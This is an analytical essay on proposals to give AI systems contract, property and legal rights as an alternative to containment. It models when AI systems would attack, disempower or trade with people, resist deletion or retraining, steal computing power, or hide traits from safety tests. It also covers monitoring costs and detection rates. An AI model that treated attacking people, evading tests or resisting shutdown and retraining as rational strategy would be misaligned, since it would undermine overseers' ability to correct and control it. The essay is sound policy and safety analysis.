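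Lopez expects these bills to replace much of today's monitoring. A system that pays for its own electricity has a reason to use less, and one that copies itself creates competitors. A public ledger would record how well each system kept its contracts, and copies would have to build their own reputations from scratch. Insurers would charge more to cover dangerous systems.

In explaining these limits, Lopez estimates only the cost of running AI. One instance of a large model might cost thousands of dollars a day, and 1,000 copies might cost millions a year. Those estimates are inconsistent, since 1,000 copies at even $1,000 a day would cost $365 million a year. Neither the case for the new rights nor the list of safeguards gives an estimate of what containment costs or what cooperation would save.

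Moving liability to the AI system mostly changes who pays. Lopez describes a company whose AI makes a decision that loses $50 million. If an independent system had a 2% chance of such a loss each year, its insurer would need to charge at least $1 million a year, and the system would have to pass that cost on to its customers. The total cost falls only if higher premiums make systems more careful.

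The plan might also leave a system close to bankruptcy with a strong reason to steal computing power, because a system that couldn't pay its hosting bills would be suspended until conditions improved. That possibility weakens Lopez's argument that a system with a legal right to continued existence has no reason to resist a temporary shutdown.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, formalize the argument for trade. They consider moderately powerful AI systems that can plan around what others will do and whose goals partly conflict with people's. These systems have some chance of winning a conflict with people, but would be taking a serious risk. Under current law they are their developers' property. A developer may retrain or delete them, and courts and police would side with the developer.

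The model is a two-player game between people and AI systems, in which each player can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them totally, while AI systems attack by permanently disempowering people. The table lists the AI systems' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
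| AI systems ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the other side ignores you, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking earns 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which assumes that attacking is better than having to defend.

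In Salib and Goldstein's dilemma, an "attack" by people could be an ordinary business decision. If a model's goals overlap with its developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. This creates an externality, because the developer gets the benefit while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Threatening to punish the model doesn't help, because it already stands to lose everything.

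In the model, protecting AI systems from deletion can produce peace, but the peace is fragile. The protection moves some of the payoff from people to the AI system when people exploit a system that obeys. With a transfer of 1,500, the system gets 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because it would have to be more than 1,000 for the system to prefer obeying and less than 999 for people to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. The system also has good reason to doubt that people will keep their word, since they lose whatever it gains.

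### How contracts change repeated play

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But people and AI systems could make small contracts, such as one to trade a vaccine for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. Property rights would let an AI system keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

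In the model, each side gains 3 from each completed trade, far less than it would gain from a successful attack. But the two sides can keep trading, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

That calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This holds only for a patient system. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth

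3/(1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a δ of 0.999, even endless trade is worth just 3,000, so attacking pays more. The discount can also stand for the chance that trade will end, for instance because a better model takes the system's place. The table applies this to trades at different intervals.

| One trade every | Time to earn 5,000 with no discounting | Highest yearly discount at which trade still beats attack |
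|---|---|---|
| Day | 4.6 years | 20% |
| Week | 32 years | 3% |
| Month | 139 years | 0.7% |

Larger trades would shorten these times. If each were worth 300, 17 trades would be enough to pass 5,000. The result depends on how much a system can earn by trading compared with what it could seize, a ratio nobody knows, and on how long the system expects to keep trading. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a system that expected to be replaced that soon would have little future income to protect.

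Even when trade is worth more than attack, peace isn't guaranteed, because the game becomes a stag hunt. Each side wants to trade if the other will, but to attack if it expects an attack. If trade is worth V in total, a side should trade only if it thinks the probability that the other will trade is above

1,000/(V − 4,000)

If V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. At 6,000 the threshold falls to 50%, and at 14,000 it falls to 10%. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than conflict, and they suggest that legal rights could also help by signalling that people intend to trade.

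Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. In one survey of research, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But no group in these studies could copy itself or do all the other's work, so the findings may not apply to AI.

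### When a selfish superintelligence would trade

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI system that is much stronger than people and gives their welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, and people own the zinc it needs. The system will buy the zinc if stealing it would bring a punishment that leaves the system worse off than paying. The threat of punishment is credible only if punishing the theft would leave people better off than letting it go.

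Thompson then takes away people's protections. The outcomes are:

| Situation | What a patient system does | What an impatient system does |
|---|---|---|
| People can't punish it but can move to a rival system | Takes a limited share | Takes everything, and people leave |
| People can't punish it or leave | Taxes them | Takes everything |
| It has only one chance to take, and people hold back production | Pays in advance | Ignores them |

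In the first two cases a patient system limits its theft, because people who lose everything will leave or produce less. Write S for the gain from taking everything, s for what the system gets in each later period after doing so, and T for the gain in each period from taking a limited share. Restraint pays if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is now the weight the system gives to the next period. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the system restrains itself when δ is at least two thirds. Trade would pay it less than either kind of theft, so it never trades.

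The last case does lead to trade. If people make only enough zinc for themselves, there is nothing worth stealing, and the system has to pay in advance to get more. It pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than ignoring people. If the zinc is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 6, the system has to value later delivery at more than 60% of immediate delivery.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if enforcement, escape and patience all fail. The paper supports that conclusion within its assumptions, but it sets a low bar for a good outcome. Thompson acknowledges that a patient system with no rivals might keep people as well-fed slaves. The model is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that people can hold back production together and that the system wants something they make. The paper is a weak argument for spending less on containment, because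 the system trades only if people can punish it or if they keep production at subsistence level until it pays them in advance.

### What cooperation would cost

Cooperation also has costs, including wages for the AI systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs about 20% as much as the inference it covers, which puts a rough ceiling on what a developer could pay and still save money. Even if trade made all that monitoring unnecessary, the developer would lose money by giving its AI systems more than a fifth of the computing used for the monitored inference to use as they liked. The ceiling would be higher if trade also prevented expensive accidents or delays.

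Promising to store an AI model's weights costs a developer very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Salib recalled in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive had talked of putting GPT-4 on a hard drive, though the stated aim was to help future historians, not to strike a bargain with GPT-4. Storage might reassure a system that fears deletion, but it gives the system no means to pursue its goals. Running the model would, but that costs much more.

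The largest cost to a developer could be losing ownership of its systems. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that companies would struggle to profit from systems with property rights, so the proposal might work like a pause on AI development. Salib agreed that if rights were simply granted at a certain level of capability, companies might stop short of that level or move to another country. He suggested that a system could instead owe its developer 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received a large but limited return.

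Suppose a hypothetical model earns $1,000 million a year and costs $400 million to run and $80 million to monitor. A developer that owns it keeps $520 million. If the model instead owned itself, paid its own running costs and owed the developer 15% of its revenue, the developer would receive $150 million. That is $370 million less, even after saving the $80 million spent on monitoring. The model would have to earn about three and a half times as much to leave the developer no worse off.

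Salib and Goldstein think paid AI labour could be worth more to people than forced labour, even when the systems are weak enough to control. This could be true if a controlled system holds back its best work, but 3.5 times as much is a lot to expect. The $370 million isn't all a loss to society, because the system may spend some of it on human goods and services. Whatever it spends on goals that people don't value is a real cost to them.

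Courts and verification would add to the cost of cooperation. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts. If a billion contracts a year produced one dispute in every 10,000, and each dispute cost $1,000 to settle, the total would be $100 million a year, which is modest compared with what developers spend on computing. Courts would also need to know which system had made each promise. A legal "person" might be one set of weights, one running copy, or one copy with its own memory and tools. Salib told Filan that the best choice would depend partly on what people could track at reasonable cost.

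Either side could also break its promises. A system that breached a small contract could pay damages, but if it used its earnings to become powerful enough to win a conflict, people would be worse off than if they had never granted it rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger, but think it arises only if a moderately powerful system can use its rights to become so powerful that people can't threaten it and it gains nothing by trading with them.

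They are also not very worried about granting rights too early, partly because people would probably unite to override those rights after a serious attack by AI systems. That possibility reassures people but weakens the promise of rights. A peaceful system could foresee that it might lose everything it owned because some other system attacked, which would shorten the future it could count on and make trade less attractive.

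### Systems that don't need to trade

A system strong enough to take what it wants may have no reason to bargain for it. Salib and Goldstein reply that even the winner of a conflict loses resources. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the total from war, and both would gain from a split that gives each more than that. But a stronger system would demand more. If it wins with probability p and war destroys a share d, it will accept nothing less than p(1 − d) of the total.

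| System's chance of winning | Resources that war destroys | Least the system would accept | Most people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | 6% |

The first row is Salib and Goldstein's example, and the others apply the same calculation to invented figures. Expected gains from later trade would make the system accept somewhat less. But the amount people must offer to keep the peace still rises with the system's power, so cooperation has the same problem that its advocates see in containment. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep this amount down by making conflict more damaging, for instance with an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, though building and guarding it would also be a containment cost.

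People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI system that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power for the search.

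Whether an AI system would gain by cooperating with people depends on what it is short of. A system short of AI chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so a system short of energy might prefer to let them starve. The two shortages are hard to separate because chips need electricity. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable system would relieve an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power.

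Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Suppose a person's work saves the system 5 units of computing, but the land and energy that keep the person alive could supply it with 8. The system would gain more by taking those resources. Filan raised the related problem that explaining a task to a person might take a very advanced system more effort than doing it. Salib conceded that trade could fail in these ways. He said the argument requires both sides to at least think it possible that profitable trade will continue indefinitely.

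### Retraining the other party

Unlike an ordinary trading partner, an AI developer can change what the other party wants. If retraining works reliably, a developer has little reason to pay wages, because it can train the system to share its aims. Trade is more useful when retraining works badly, but then the developer also knows less about what the system wants and whether it will keep an agreement. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade requires only that the system respond to incentives, whatever its goals. This covers many possible goals, but Salib accepted that there would be no basis for cooperation with a system that valued human suffering above everything else.

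A promise to respect a system's goals would have to limit retraining, which could be very expensive. Training improves a model through many small changes to its weights. Filan pointed out that if a model gained the right to refuse further changes at some level of ability, its developer might have to stop training there. Salib, who hadn't considered this much before, thought such a right could limit the capability that developers get from training, and that this might be a good thing. A developer would probably consider that limit a far larger loss than the cost of monitoring.

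A developer could get around the ceiling by releasing one copy of the model and continuing to train another. The released copy would keep its goals, but it would soon compete with more capable versions of itself for the same work and chips. That would reduce its future earnings and so weaken its reason to cooperate.

### Trade needs enforcement

The leading advocates of AI rights would keep some containment. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. They would also consider making systems log their use of computing, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights. Lopez would cap the size of new systems' transactions, require human oversight of critical decisions, and isolate systems that broke the law. These measures would cost money in addition to the cost of wages and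 courts.

Trading with AI systems could make some monitoring cheaper, because a lower chance of detection can deter a system that has more to lose. Suppose a system could gain g by cheating and would lose property and future income worth L if caught. It has a reason to behave if the probability of detection is greater than g/L. If it could gain 5 and lose 10, the monitor has to catch more than half of all cheating, but if it could lose 100, anything above 5% is enough. A system that expects to be deleted whatever it does has nothing to lose, so no detection rate would deter it.

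In the earlier example of layered monitoring, halving the share of runs that the detector flagged cut the overhead from 10% to 5.5% of the monitored computing. If giving the system a stake made it safe to flag fewer runs, the developer would save money as long as the stake cost less than the 4.5% of computing saved. Developers could test whether this holds for real systems, starting with small offences such as cheating on a coding task. They would have to check that a system responded to the stake itself, and hadn't just learned to behave well whenever someone offered it one.

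Some forms of containment would still conflict with trade. Salib told Filan that controlling a system so that it does only what its owner wants counts as an attack in the model. A safety test has a similar effect if failing it means deletion or retraining, because the system then has a reason to hide what the test is meant to detect. Salib would monitor systems for specific violations and impose fines before harsher penalties, and might pay systems more if they accepted closer monitoring. A developer taking this approach could keep much of its monitoring equipment but would have to give up some of its power to change or delete systems at will.

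Trade also helps least against the worst danger, which is an AI system seizing power. Fines and lost income can deter a system from cheating on a contract because the courts will still exist afterwards, but a system that seized power would never face the penalty. Having a lot to lose might make a system less willing to risk a failed attempt, but only containment would lower its chance of success.
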